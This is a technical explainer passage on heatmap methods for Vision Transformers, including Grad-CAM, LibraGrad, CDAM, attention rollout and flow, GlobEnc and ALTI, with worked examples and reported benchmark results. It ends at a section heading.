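According to Wall and colleagues, F1 is a common choice, and the widely used library pytorch-grad-cam uses it. They describe F1 as free of context from other patches because it comes before attention, but this is true only in the first layer. In layer 12, F1 follows eleven attention steps, so its rows contain information from across the photograph.

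Any tensor in an earlier layer also has a path to the score, because at least one attention step follows it. Choosing an earlier target layer is therefore an easy fix for a blank map. It restores the gradients but not the even pooling that made Grad-CAM equal to CAM.

### A map that puts two patches in the wrong order

The smallest example has one head and two patches. [CLS] attends to patch 1 with weight 0.90, to patch 2 with weight 0.05 and to itself with weight 0.05. Suppose that everything after the attention step is linear, and that each value vector, projected onto the direction that raises the dog score, gives 1 for patch 1, 4 for patch 2 and 0 for [CLS]. The dog score is then

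$$0.90 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 0 = 1.10.$$

Patch 1 contributed 0.90 and patch 2 contributed 0.20. To apply Grad-CAM to the value tensor, write $a_i$ for the attention weights, $v_i$ for the values and $w$ for the class direction. The score is $\sum_i a_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$, so the gradient at $v_i$ is $a_i w$. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the two patches, which replaces 0.90 and 0.05 with their mean, 0.475:

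| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from [CLS] | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Class score of the value | 1 | 4 |
| Contribution to the dog score | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM, patch-average weights | 0.475 | 1.9 |
| Grad-CAM, [CLS]-gradient weights | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Both versions of Grad-CAM score patch 2 four times as high as patch 1, although patch 1 contributed 4.5 times as much as patch 2. Their heatmaps are identical after rescaling for display. Multiplying each value by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, gives the correct contributions, 0.90 for patch 1 and 0.20 for patch 2.

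Attention weights in a row sum to one, so the average over $N$ patches is always $(1 - a_{\mathrm{CLS}})/N$, which is 0.95/2 = 0.475 in the example. For a fixed number of patches, this average depends only on [CLS]'s attention weight on itself, not on how the remaining weight is divided among the patches. Swapping the two patches' weights would change their contributions to 0.05 and 3.6, but the Grad-CAM map would still show 0.475 and 1.9.

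Global average pooling would give each of the two patches a weight of 0.5. Their contributions would be 0.5 and 2, and Grad-CAM would return those numbers because the two gradients are already equal.

With one head, attention violates only the condition that locations count equally, because a patch's attention weight scales all its channels together. With twelve heads, a patch can receive a large weight in one head and almost none in another, so the relative importance of the channels also varies from patch to patch. This violates the condition that a channel's weight doesn't depend on position.

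At F1 the gradients also include the path through the keys, so the formula for the average is more complicated, but the value path still has the same problem. The example shows that Grad-CAM can reverse the order of two patches, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

The contributions of 0.90 and 0.20 also treat the attention weights as fixed, whereas a removal test lets them change. If one blocks patch 1 inside the attention computation, as Poolpol and colleagues did in their tests, the softmax redistributes that patch's weight between patch 2 and [CLS]. Each then gets 0.5, and the dog score rises from 1.10 to 2. By that test, patch 1 was lowering the score, because it took attention away from a patch with stronger evidence. Grad-CAM's order agrees with the removal test here only by coincidence, since its map would be the same for any other division of attention between the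 two patches.

### What papers report when they use Grad-CAM on transformers

For their audit, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar on 17 April 2026 for papers from 2021 onwards that mention both Grad-CAM and Vision Transformers. They kept papers publicly available from the Computer Vision Foundation, the NeurIPS proceedings or the journal IEEE Access, which left about 550. They then screened these manually and added some earlier works that the papers relied on, which produced the final 175. They included close relatives of Grad-CAM, such as Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, and some networks that are only partly transformers.

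They sorted the papers by the support each gave for using the method on a transformer:

| Support given | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cited only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justified the use, or explicitly relied on earlier work with transformers | 26 |
| Cited such work without stating that they used its method | 18 |
| Cited only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 |
| Cited no earlier Grad-CAM work | 13 |

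Only the 26 papers in the second row gave a clear basis for their use of Grad-CAM. Thirteen specified a distinct adaptation, and the other 13 adopted one of these. Six of the 13 adaptations combine token features, as in the six steps above, and seven apply gradients to attention maps. The most popular adaptation, which eight papers adopted, comes from ALBEF, a model that processes images and text together and has cross-attention maps between the two. This adaptation offers little guidance for a plain image classifier.

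Adaptations based on token features differ in how they combine gradients and features, as well as in which tensor they use. In a transformer for classifying lung nodules, Xue and colleagues (2025) averaged the gradients over the embedding dimensions, which gives one weight per patch instead of one per channel. Their published formula adds up the weighted tokens, but Wall and colleagues found no full explanation of how the result becomes a spatial map. Ming and colleagues (2024) multiplied gradients and features entry by entry before summing, which is closer to HiResCAM than to Grad-CAM.

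In 135 of the 175 papers, the heatmaps served only as illustrations. Another 23 used them as part of a method, for example to select patches or start a segmentation, and 17 used them for quantitative analysis. Where the heatmap is part of the method, an unspecified choice can change the system's output as well as the figures.

Wall and colleagues ask authors to report:

- the layer and the exact tensor;
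- the score they differentiate, and whether they take it before or after the softmax;
- what they do with [CLS] and other tokens that belong to no patch;
- how they combine gradients, channels and heads;
- how they turn the result into an image.

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of tensor. When Grad-CAM differentiates raw scores, it highlights a region that raises two classes' scores equally in both maps, as in the example of the dome and the palace. If the classifier has only those two classes, the gradient of either softmax probability is zero there because the two effects cancel. CLIP-ES (Lin and colleagues, 2023), a segmentation method built on the image-and-text model CLIP, differentiates the probability for this reason.

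CLIP-ES compared Grad-CAM maps from two readouts, one that summarises the image with [CLS] and one that averages the patch tokens. Averaging localised objects more completely and accurately, while [CLS] gave sharper maps that covered less of the object. The score depends on the readout, so the two maps explain different scores, and the better-looking map does not necessarily explain the original model better.

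Wall and colleagues allow authors who are short of space to cite a work that fully specifies the adaptation, but they don't consider a citation to the original Grad-CAM paper or a code library sufficient. They also want claims about a map to match the tensor used to compute it, so a map made from attention weights should not be described as if it came from patch features.

The audit doesn't rank the adaptations or test whether any of them is faithful, and how well a map is documented doesn't determine whether it is correct. The sample is not a census, and classifying vague descriptions sometimes took judgement. The counts are good evidence about reporting habits at these venues, but they don't measure how many of the published heatmaps are misleading.

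### LibraGrad: correcting the gradients

Even without averaging, gradients in a transformer can measure contributions inaccurately. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024; CVPR 2025) traces this to operations that multiply or divide one quantity computed from the input by another.

Their criterion is completeness, which requires that all the inputs and biases, each multiplied by its gradient, add up to the output. For $y = 3x + 2$ at $x = 4$, the input contributes 4 × 3 = 12 and the bias contributes 2 × 1 = 2, which add up to the output of 14. Convolutions, average pooling and ReLUs all satisfy this, except at isolated points where a ReLU switches on or off.

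The credits assigned to the inputs don't add up to the output when the inputs are multiplied or divided. For 3 × 4 = 12, each factor gets credit for the full 12, so the total is 24, which is too high. For 6/2 = 3, the numerator gets 3 and the denominator gets −3, so the total is zero, which is too low.

Layer normalisation has the second problem. It divides a token's entries by their standard deviation, which itself depends on those entries. Doubling the token doubles both, so the output stays the same. The products of entries and gradients therefore add up to almost zero, however much the token contributed. (They would be exactly zero without a tiny constant that the network adds to avoid dividing by zero.)

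LibraGrad changes the backward pass but not the network's predictions. It treats the divisor in layer normalisation, the gate in activation functions such as GELU, and the attention weights as constants, so gradients in attention flow only through the values. Where a network multiplies two branches together, LibraGrad halves the gradient of each.

Mehri and colleagues tested the correction on transformers from seven model families, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs for deletion and 5,000 for segmentation. Their deletion measure tracks how much accuracy suffers when patches disappear hottest first, and unlike the deletion AUC described earlier, higher is better. Segmentation AP (average precision) measures how well the heat separates object from background. The averages over the seven models were:

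| Method | Deletion, ordinary gradients | Deletion, LibraGrad | Segmentation, ordinary gradients | Segmentation, LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM+ | 39.8 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| HiResCAM | 34.2 | 50.6 | 48.5 | 65.1 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

GradCAM+ is a variant of Grad-CAM. FullGrad+ sums the products of activations and gradients from every layer, along with those of the biases. Random order scored 25.4 on deletion and 38.3 on segmentation.

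HiResCAM multiplies before averaging, which is exact for some convolutional networks, but uncorrected gradients can make it perform worse than random order on a transformer. On ViT-L, a larger Vision Transformer, it scored 25.7 on deletion, below the 29.5 for random order. Correcting the gradients with LibraGrad raised its score to 49.0.

GradCAM+ gained the least of the three, which fits the two-patch example. In that example, the path from the values to the score contains no division or product that LibraGrad would alter, so Grad-CAM would still average the weights 0.90 and 0.05 and return 0.475 and 1.9. The table supports this explanation only weakly, because the three methods differ in more than their averaging.

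GradCAM+ improved deletion scores for all seven models, by 3.2 to 19.9 points, but its segmentation scores fell for two of them, from 44.3 to 41.7 on SigLIP-L and from 60.3 to 46.7 on DeiT3-H. These results don't quite support the claim of "universally better" attributions in the paper's full title.

Mehri and colleagues also tested the correction with parts removed, using FullGrad+ on the EVA2-S model. The full correction scored 71.7 on deletion, compared with 48.0 for ordinary gradients. The score was 49.9 without the layer-normalisation part, 65.2 without the attention part, and 61.2 without either. Removing both parts gave a better score than removing the layer-normalisation part alone, so the parts evidently interact, and a partial implementation may bring almost no benefit.

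LibraGrad also helped on MLP-Mixer, a network without attention. Mehri and colleagues conclude that the core problem is unbalanced gradients rather than attention. The evidence supports this conclusion for methods that multiply each activation by its own gradient. Grad-CAM also averages over patches that [CLS] weighted unequally, and correcting the gradients doesn't solve that problem.

### CDAM: one score per token

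Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, drop the averaging. Their method, CDAM, computes for each token

$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial T_{ij}},$$

where $T_{ij}$ is entry $j$ of token $i$ at F1 in the last layer. This is HiResCAM's formula applied to tokens, except that CDAM keeps negative scores and displays them as evidence against the class.

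They found that tokens taken after layer normalisation worked far better than tokens taken before it. LibraGrad's analysis explains why. In the last layer, a patch token can affect [CLS] only through the layer normalisation, which cancels any change in the token's overall size. Multiplying the unnormalised token by its gradient therefore gives almost exactly zero for every patch, which leaves the map nearly blank.

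CDAM would return the two-patch contributions of 0.90 and 0.20 if gradients flowed only through the values. Brocki and colleagues argue that CDAM does reduce to attention times the relevance of the value. They base this on observing that patches with zero attention always had a CDAM score of zero, but admit that they have no theoretical reason for the remaining terms to vanish.

Those terms don't need to vanish. In the simplified network of the example, without biases, the full gradient gives

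$$S_{i,c} = a_i\,\big[\,s_i + m_i\,(s_i - S_c)\,\big],$$

where $s_i$ is the class score of the value and $m_i$ is the match between query and key before the softmax. The second term comes from the keys, and it too is multiplied by $a_i$. A patch with no attention therefore scores zero whether or not this term matters elsewhere.

The second term can change which patch scores higher. Matches of 2.89 for patch 1 and 0 for both patch 2 and [CLS] produce the attention weights in the example, and CDAM then gives patch 1 a score of 0.64 and patch 2 a score of 0.20. Adding 2 to all three matches does not change the attention weights or the contributions, but it changes the CDAM scores to 0.46 and 0.49. Treating the attention weights as constants, as LibraGrad does, removes the second term and gives 0.90 and 0.20 in both cases.

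Brocki and colleagues compared CDAM with Grad-CAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs containing several objects, using a small transformer with 8-pixel patches. In one test, they blurred pixels in order of importance, once from the most important and once from the least, and measured the area between the two curves of the class score. The methods scored nearly the same, 643 for Grad-CAM and 632 for CDAM. In another test, they blurred random squares and correlated the change in the class score with the sum of the map's values in each square. CDAM did clearly better, with 12.2 against 8.6. It was also somewhat better at separating the classes in a photograph. On a version of the first test that compares the map for the right class with the map for another object in the picture, it scored 739 against 681. Averaging CDAM over 50 slightly noisy copies of the tokens raised its score on the first test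 to 827 but required 50 gradient computations.

It is hard to tell which version of Grad-CAM the paper tested. The paper describes it as using gradients at the output of the final attention layer, but the patch gradients there are zero, which would make the map blank. A blank map is unlikely to have scored 643, so the baseline probably used an earlier tensor or a different kind of weight.

CDAM explains only the last layer and the classifier. It can show that a particular token contributed evidence for "dog" to [CLS], but not which parts of the photograph influenced that token in the eleven layers before.

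## Attention rollout and its assumption about the residual path

Unlike CDAM, attention rollout traces the [CLS] token back through every layer to the patches, using only the attention matrices and a fixed rule for the residual path. The rule gives attention and the residual path equal weight in every layer, but nothing in training makes their contributions equal. In two widely used language models, researchers found that attention's average share was under a fifth and varied greatly between tokens.

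### Deriving the method

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced rollout for language models, whose tokens are words or parts of words. Because attention mixes information across tokens, high attention to a word's position in a later layer doesn't establish that the word itself mattered. One has to trace the information at that position back to the input.

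The derivation starts from the attention half of a layer, which adds the attention output to each token's old vector, and simplifies it in three ways:

1. Average the matrices of all attention heads into one matrix $A$.
2. Leave out layer normalisation and the value and output projections, so that attention averages the token vectors themselves.
3. Leave out the MLP, which moves no information between tokens.

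With the tokens as the rows of a matrix $Z$, the layer becomes

$$Z' = Z + AZ = (I + A)\,Z.$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual path. Each row of $A$ and each row of $I$ sums to one, so the rows of $I + A$ sum to two. Halving them gives the rollout factor of layer $\ell$, and multiplying the factors in order, with the last layer on the left, gives the rollout:

$$\hat A_\ell = \tfrac12 A_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots \hat A_1.$$

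The entry $R_{ij}$ is the total weight of all routes by which information could travel from input token $j$ to final token $i$, where a route's weight is the product of the weights along it. For an image classifier, one takes the [CLS] row, drops the entry for [CLS] and arranges the other 196 numbers in the 14 by 14 grid.

*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes rollout as a simplified version of the model that keeps only attention and identity matrices. Rollout would be exact for a network with only these operations, but its accuracy for a real transformer depends on how much the omitted parts matter.

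### Two layers by hand

Take a network with two layers and three tokens: [CLS], patch 1 and patch 2, in that order. The first layer's attention matrix and its rollout factor are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.4\\ 0 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.2\\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the second layer, [CLS] attends to itself with weight 0.2, to patch 1 with weight 0.8 and to patch 2 not at all. Mixing this row with the identity gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The second layer's other two rows don't matter here, because the classifier uses only [CLS]. The [CLS] row of the rollout is

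$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 & 0\end{pmatrix}\hat A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & 0.26 & 0.32\end{pmatrix}.$$

A heatmap of the last layer's raw attention would highlight only patch 1. Rollout scores patch 2 higher than patch 1, at 0.32 against 0.26. Of this 0.32, 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 comes from [CLS] attending directly to patch 2 in the first layer. The other 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 comes through patch 1, which attended to patch 2 one layer before [CLS] attended to patch 1.

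### Attention flow

In the same paper, Abnar and Zuidema proposed a second method, attention flow, which also uses the rollout factors but treats their entries as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. The score of an input token is the maximum flow between it and the final [CLS] token.

In the example, patch 2 has one route through [CLS], with capacities 0.6 and 0.2, and one through patch 1, with capacities 0.4 and 0.5. Each route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so patch 2 scores 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Patch 1 scores 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The scores don't sum to one because each is calculated separately, with all the pipes available to one input token.

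With more layers, the routes to an input token share pipes, so their capacities no longer add up and computing the flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, the paper gives a running time of order $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow. For ViT-Base, which has 12 layers and 197 tokens, the second expression is about 470,000 times as large as the first. This is probably one reason rollout is more common than flow for images.

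### The original experiments

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a task where the word that determines the answer is known. A model saw a sentence up to its verb and had to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should agree with "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. They trained a small transformer with 6 layers, 8 heads and 128-dimensional vectors, and it reached 96% accuracy.

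They compared the scores of the input words with two other measures of importance. The first, blank-out, replaces one word at a time with a placeholder and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The second uses the gradient of the output with respect to each word's input vector. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation, averaged over 2,000 sentences. The correlation is 1 if two measures put the words in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

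| Compared with | Method | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Blank-out | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out | Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Gradients | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
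| Gradients | Flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

At the last layer, rollout's agreement with blank-out was 0.71, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. But raw attention from the first layer reached 0.69 without any multiplication. For agreement with gradients, rollout scored 0.54 and first-layer raw attention scored 0.53. In this experiment, rollout therefore clearly outperformed raw attention from the later layers, but barely outperformed raw attention from the best single layer.

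The advantage was also very small on a second model, a DistilBERT that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Over 100 sentences, the last layer's correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Abnar and Zuidema warned that the methods rest on many simplifying assumptions. They didn't test any image models or any residual weight other than one half.

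### What the half-and-half weight implies

The weight of one half follows from the second simplification in the derivation. Without the value and output projections, the attention output is an average of token vectors, so it can't be longer than the longest of them. In a trained network, the projections can shrink or enlarge these vectors by any factor, while the residual path carries the old vector unchanged, so the attention output and the residual have equal size only by chance.

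Suppose a token's residual vector is ten times as large as the attention output in every layer. The share that stays in place is then 10/11 per layer. Leaving aside what a token receives by attending to itself, the share that stays in place over 12 layers is

$$\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^{12} \approx 0.32, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \left(\tfrac12\right)^{12} \approx 0.0002$$

under rollout's rule. The rule therefore understates this share by a factor of about 1,300.

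Since the software drops the [CLS] entry and rescales the rest, one might expect the wrong weight to change only the brightness of the map. It can also change the order of the patches. Repeating the two-layer example with weights of 10/11 for the identity and 1/11 for attention gives a different result:

| Weight of attention in each layer | [CLS] | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (rollout) | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
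| 1/11 | 0.877 | 0.083 | 0.040 |

Patch 1 now scores twice as high as patch 2. The route from patch 2 through patch 1 needs two attention steps, so its weight contains the factor 1/11 twice, while the direct routes contain it once. Rollout's rule overweights indirect routes whenever attention's real share is below one half. If the share is very small and the same in every layer, the map approaches the sum of the raw [CLS] attention rows.

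### Measurements in language models

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much each input token contributes to a token's vector after the attention half of a layer. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words. The vector is exactly the sum of one contribution from each input token, plus a constant. This remains true with layer normalisation, because each contribution can be divided by the standard deviation of the whole sum.

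For each token, they compared the length of the total contribution from other tokens with the length of the token's own contribution, which includes the residual path and the token's attention to itself. The mixing ratio is the first length divided by the sum of the two. They computed it in several ways:

| Calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
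| Rollout's rule | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Actual vectors, with the residual path | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Applying BERT-base's average of 18.8% to all 12 layers would leave a share of about 0.08 in place, compared with about 0.0003 using the 48.6% from rollout's rule. This calculation is rough because individual ratios ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. The ratio also tended to fall with depth and was higher in smaller models, at 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large. Replacing one half with another constant would therefore still be wrong for most tokens and layers.

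Kobayashi and colleagues found several reasons for the low ratios. The value and output projections shrink a typical vector slightly in the larger models, by an average factor of 0.88 in BERT-base. Heads also tend to give their largest weights to tokens with small value vectors, which means that much of the attention adds little to the output. The learned scale in layer normalisation also shrinks the attention output more than the residual vector.

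A contribution's effect on the class score depends on its direction as well as its length. A short vector that points in the "dog" direction can matter more than a long one at right angles to it. The measurements are strong evidence against equal contributions in these models, but they don't give the correct weights for a class heatmap.

### GlobEnc and ALTI

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the factors with measured contributions. It extends the decomposition of Kobayashi's group to the second layer normalisation, which follows the MLP in BERT. It measures each contribution by its vector length, so the residual share varies from token to token. It leaves out the direct contribution of the MLP, which is nonlinear.

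Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for three tasks: judging sentiment (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). They correlated each method's word scores with gradient times input, which multiplies each word's input vector by its gradient. Every method in the table multiplies its matrices across the layers.

| Matrix used in each layer | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
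|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, no residual path | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, fixed half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, fixed half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, measured residual share | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The second and third rows come closest to isolating the residual weight, although the third also removes each token's attention to itself. Measuring the residual weight instead of fixing it at one half raised the correlation by between 0.32 and 0.43. Keeping it at one half but replacing attention weights with vector lengths raised the correlation by between 0.35 and 0.72. The fixed residual weight and the missing value vectors are therefore the two large errors in rollout.

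A partial correction can also make results worse. When Modarressi and colleagues included only the first of the two layer normalisations, the correlation on SST-2 dropped from 0.73 to −0.21. They found that the most extreme learned scales in the two normalisations tend to counteract each other, and suggested that the effects partly cancel when a method includes both.

A high correlation with gradient times input shows only that the two methods agree. LibraGrad showed that the products of activations and gradients in a transformer can themselves misstate contributions. ALTI provides stronger evidence because its test removes words from the input.

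Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, designed ALTI to take the direction of each contribution into account as well as its length. The closer a contribution lies to the layer's attention-block output, the more credit it gets. If $T_j$ is the contribution of token $j$ to the output $y$, its unscaled credit is

$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_j\rVert_1\big),$$

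where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the total makes the credits sum to one.

For example, if a token contributes (4, 0) to its own output and another token contributes (−1, 1), the output is (3, 1). By ordinary vector length, the other token gets 26% of the credit. Under ALTI, the token's own contribution gets 4 − 2 = 2 and the other token's gets 4 − 4 = 0, so all the credit goes to the residual path and the token's attention to itself. Zero seems too low because the other token did change the output, but ALTI does account for the partial cancellation between the two contributions.

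Ferrando and colleagues did not report correlations with gradients for the three methods. They used two removal tests instead. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the highest-scoring words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain, so lower is better. For BERT on SST-2, the results were:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
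|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 |

The order was the same on both tests for all six model-dataset combinations in the main comparison. Five gradient methods scored between 0.199 and 0.223 on comprehensiveness for BERT on SST-2, above GlobEnc. GlobEnc was less faithful than gradients in this study despite closely matching them in another, although the two studies used different fine-tuned models. ALTI's gain over rollout comes from both better residual weights and using the actual vectors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rollout's fixed residual weight of one half.

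*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out that neither method accounts for how the MLP changes a token, and calls rollout's assumption of equal contributions unjustified. Its alternative, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much each token's output from the whole layer changes. This measurement includes the MLP and the residual path without a separate weight for either.

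### Layer normalisation and LayerScale

The percentages for BERT and RoBERTa don't carry over to Vision Transformers, partly because ViT applies layer normalisation at a different point. BERT adds the attention output to the token's vector and then normalises the sum, which returns the vector to a standard scale after every step. ViT normalises a copy of the vector before attention and never rescales the original on the residual path between layers.

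ViT normalises tokens before attention, so doubling every token doubles the residual vectors but leaves the attention output about the same size. If the attention output has length 1, doubling the residual vector's length from 2 to 4 reduces attention's share of their combined length from 1/3 to 1/5. The attention matrix doesn't change, so rollout gives the same factor.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared the length of the residual vector with that of the attention or MLP output in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. In the first half of the network, the residual path dominated for [CLS], while attention and the MLP contributed a lot to the patch tokens. In the second half, the pattern reversed. No single residual weight therefore fits both kinds of token or both halves of the network. Rollout probably overstates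 how much [CLS] takes from the patches in early layers and how much the patches mix in later ones.

*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) examined DINOv2, a family of Vision Transformers trained without labels. In the larger models, the last layer receives an almost finished [CLS] vector through the residual path and makes only small corrections from the patches. Rollout would still assign half of the [CLS] vector to that layer's attention.

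Some networks also scale the attention output explicitly. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, introduced LayerScale to make deep Vision Transformers easier to train. It multiplies each channel of the attention output by its own learned number before the residual addition:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d)\,\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)).$$

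The MLP output is scaled the same way, with its own set of numbers. Both sets start training at 0.1 for networks of up to 18 layers, 0.00001 for 24 layers and 0.000001 for deeper ones, so each layer at first passes its input on almost unchanged. In a trained 36-layer network, Touvron and colleagues found that the output of an attention or MLP branch was on average 20% as long as the vector it was added to, or about one sixth of their combined length.

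Because every channel has its own multiplier, a single residual weight can't describe the layer exactly. Touvron and colleagues also note that folding the multipliers into the preceding weight matrix doesn't change what the network computes. A network without explicit LayerScale can have the same unequal split hidden in its output projection. For a given input to a layer, changing this projection alters attention's share but not the layer's attention matrix, so no rule that uses only attention matrices can recover the share.

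*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) reports a clear mismatch between rollout and the behaviour of DINOv2, which uses LayerScale. Rollout of the 24-layer version implies that every token should end up with nearly the same mixture of the input, but the network's patch tokens remain distinct enough to outline objects and estimate depth. Rola attributes the difference to the value projections, the MLP, layer normalisation and the residual weights, which rollout omits or misstates. The measurements don't separate these causes.

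### Measuring the residual share in newer methods

Newer methods estimate the residual share from gradients. *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (2023) weights attention and the residual path separately by activations multiplied by gradients. GradSkip, a method for Vision Transformers that Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, computes one weight per layer and image:

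$$\beta_{\text{main}} = \frac{\sum |g \cdot O_\ell|}{\sum |g \cdot O_\ell| + \sum |g \cdot O_{\ell-1}|}.$$

Here $O_{\ell-1}$ and $O_\ell$ are the token vectors before and after the layer, $g$ is the rescaled gradient at the layer's output, and the sums run over all patches and channels. The residual path gets the remaining weight, $1 - \beta_{\text{main}}$.

This weight depends on the image, but it may not measure the intended quantity. If $O_\ell$ is the output after the residual addition, as the paper's definition suggests, it already contains $O_{\ell-1}$. A layer that added nothing would then have $O_\ell = O_{\ell-1}$, and the formula would give its main path a weight of one half instead of zero. Buratti and colleagues report that GradSkip is more faithful than earlier methods, but it also changes how heads are weighted, so its overall scores don't establish that the residual formula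 is accurate.

### The case for the simple rule

Rollout needs one forward pass, no gradients, and no tuning, and it works with any transformer that exposes square attention matrices. It also accounts for the residual path, which is why *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) chose it over single-layer attention or an average over layers. That paper also used the rollout map in its training objective, which was meant to bring a Vision Transformer's attention closer to people's. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies the half-and-half rule unchanged to a Vision Transformer, because it stays close to how the network routes information.

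Some evidence supports using a fixed residual weight rather than none. When Modarressi and colleagues used vector lengths, adding a fixed residual weight of one half raised the correlations from 0.44 to 0.48 on SST-2, from 0.47 to 0.55 on MNLI and from 0.43 to 0.48 on HateXplain. With raw attention weights, the same change made almost no difference on two tasks and lowered the correlation on the third.

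The evidence for multiplying matrices across layers is stronger. On SST-2, GlobEnc's last-layer matrix alone reached a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.77 for the product of the matrices from all 12 layers. Both GlobEnc and ALTI take this multiplication from rollout.

Saving compute is a weaker argument for keeping the half. GlobEnc also measures its shares from a forward pass without gradients, though it needs the value vectors and the layer's weights. Modarressi and colleagues computed the maps for all their attention-based and vector-based methods on 256 sentences in five seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

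## Averaging attention heads

Rollout first averages the attention heads in each layer into one matrix, which gives every head the same weight. Heads differ widely in how much they add to the layer's output, and some add almost nothing. The averaged matrix can therefore put most of its weight on a patch that barely affected the class score. Later methods correct this with gradients or value vectors, though most keep some of rollout's other assumptions.

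### What a multi-head layer computes

A ViT-Base layer joins the outputs of its twelve heads end to end and multiplies the result by an output projection. Cutting that projection into twelve blocks, one per head, turns the layer into a sum. Without biases,

$$\mathrm{MSA}(Z) = \sum_h A_h\, Z\, W_V^h W_O^h = \sum_h A_h\, Z\, M_h.$$

The rows of $Z$ are the normalised tokens, $A_h$ is the attention matrix of head $h$, and $M_h$ combines the head's value projection $W_V^h$ with its block $W_O^h$ of the output projection. The head uses $M_h$ to map each token to a vector, which may be long, short, or irrelevant to the class, and weights these vectors by $A_h$.

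Let $H$ be the number of heads, and let $\bar A$ and $\bar M$ be the averages of the attention matrices and the projections. The same sum is then

$$\sum_h A_h Z M_h = H\,\bar A\, Z\, \bar M + \sum_h (A_h - \bar A)\, Z\, (M_h - \bar M).$$

The first term is the output of a layer with a single averaged attention matrix, and the second is the error. The error vanishes if all heads attend identically. If they attend differently, it is guaranteed to vanish only when all heads share the same projection. Rollout omits the projections, which amounts to treating them as equal, so averaging appears to cause no error within its simplified model.

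Attention heads have separate projections and contribute unequally. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita and colleagues scored the relevance of each head in a language transformer and concluded that a few specialised heads contributed most and the rest could be pruned.

### Eight heads and one object

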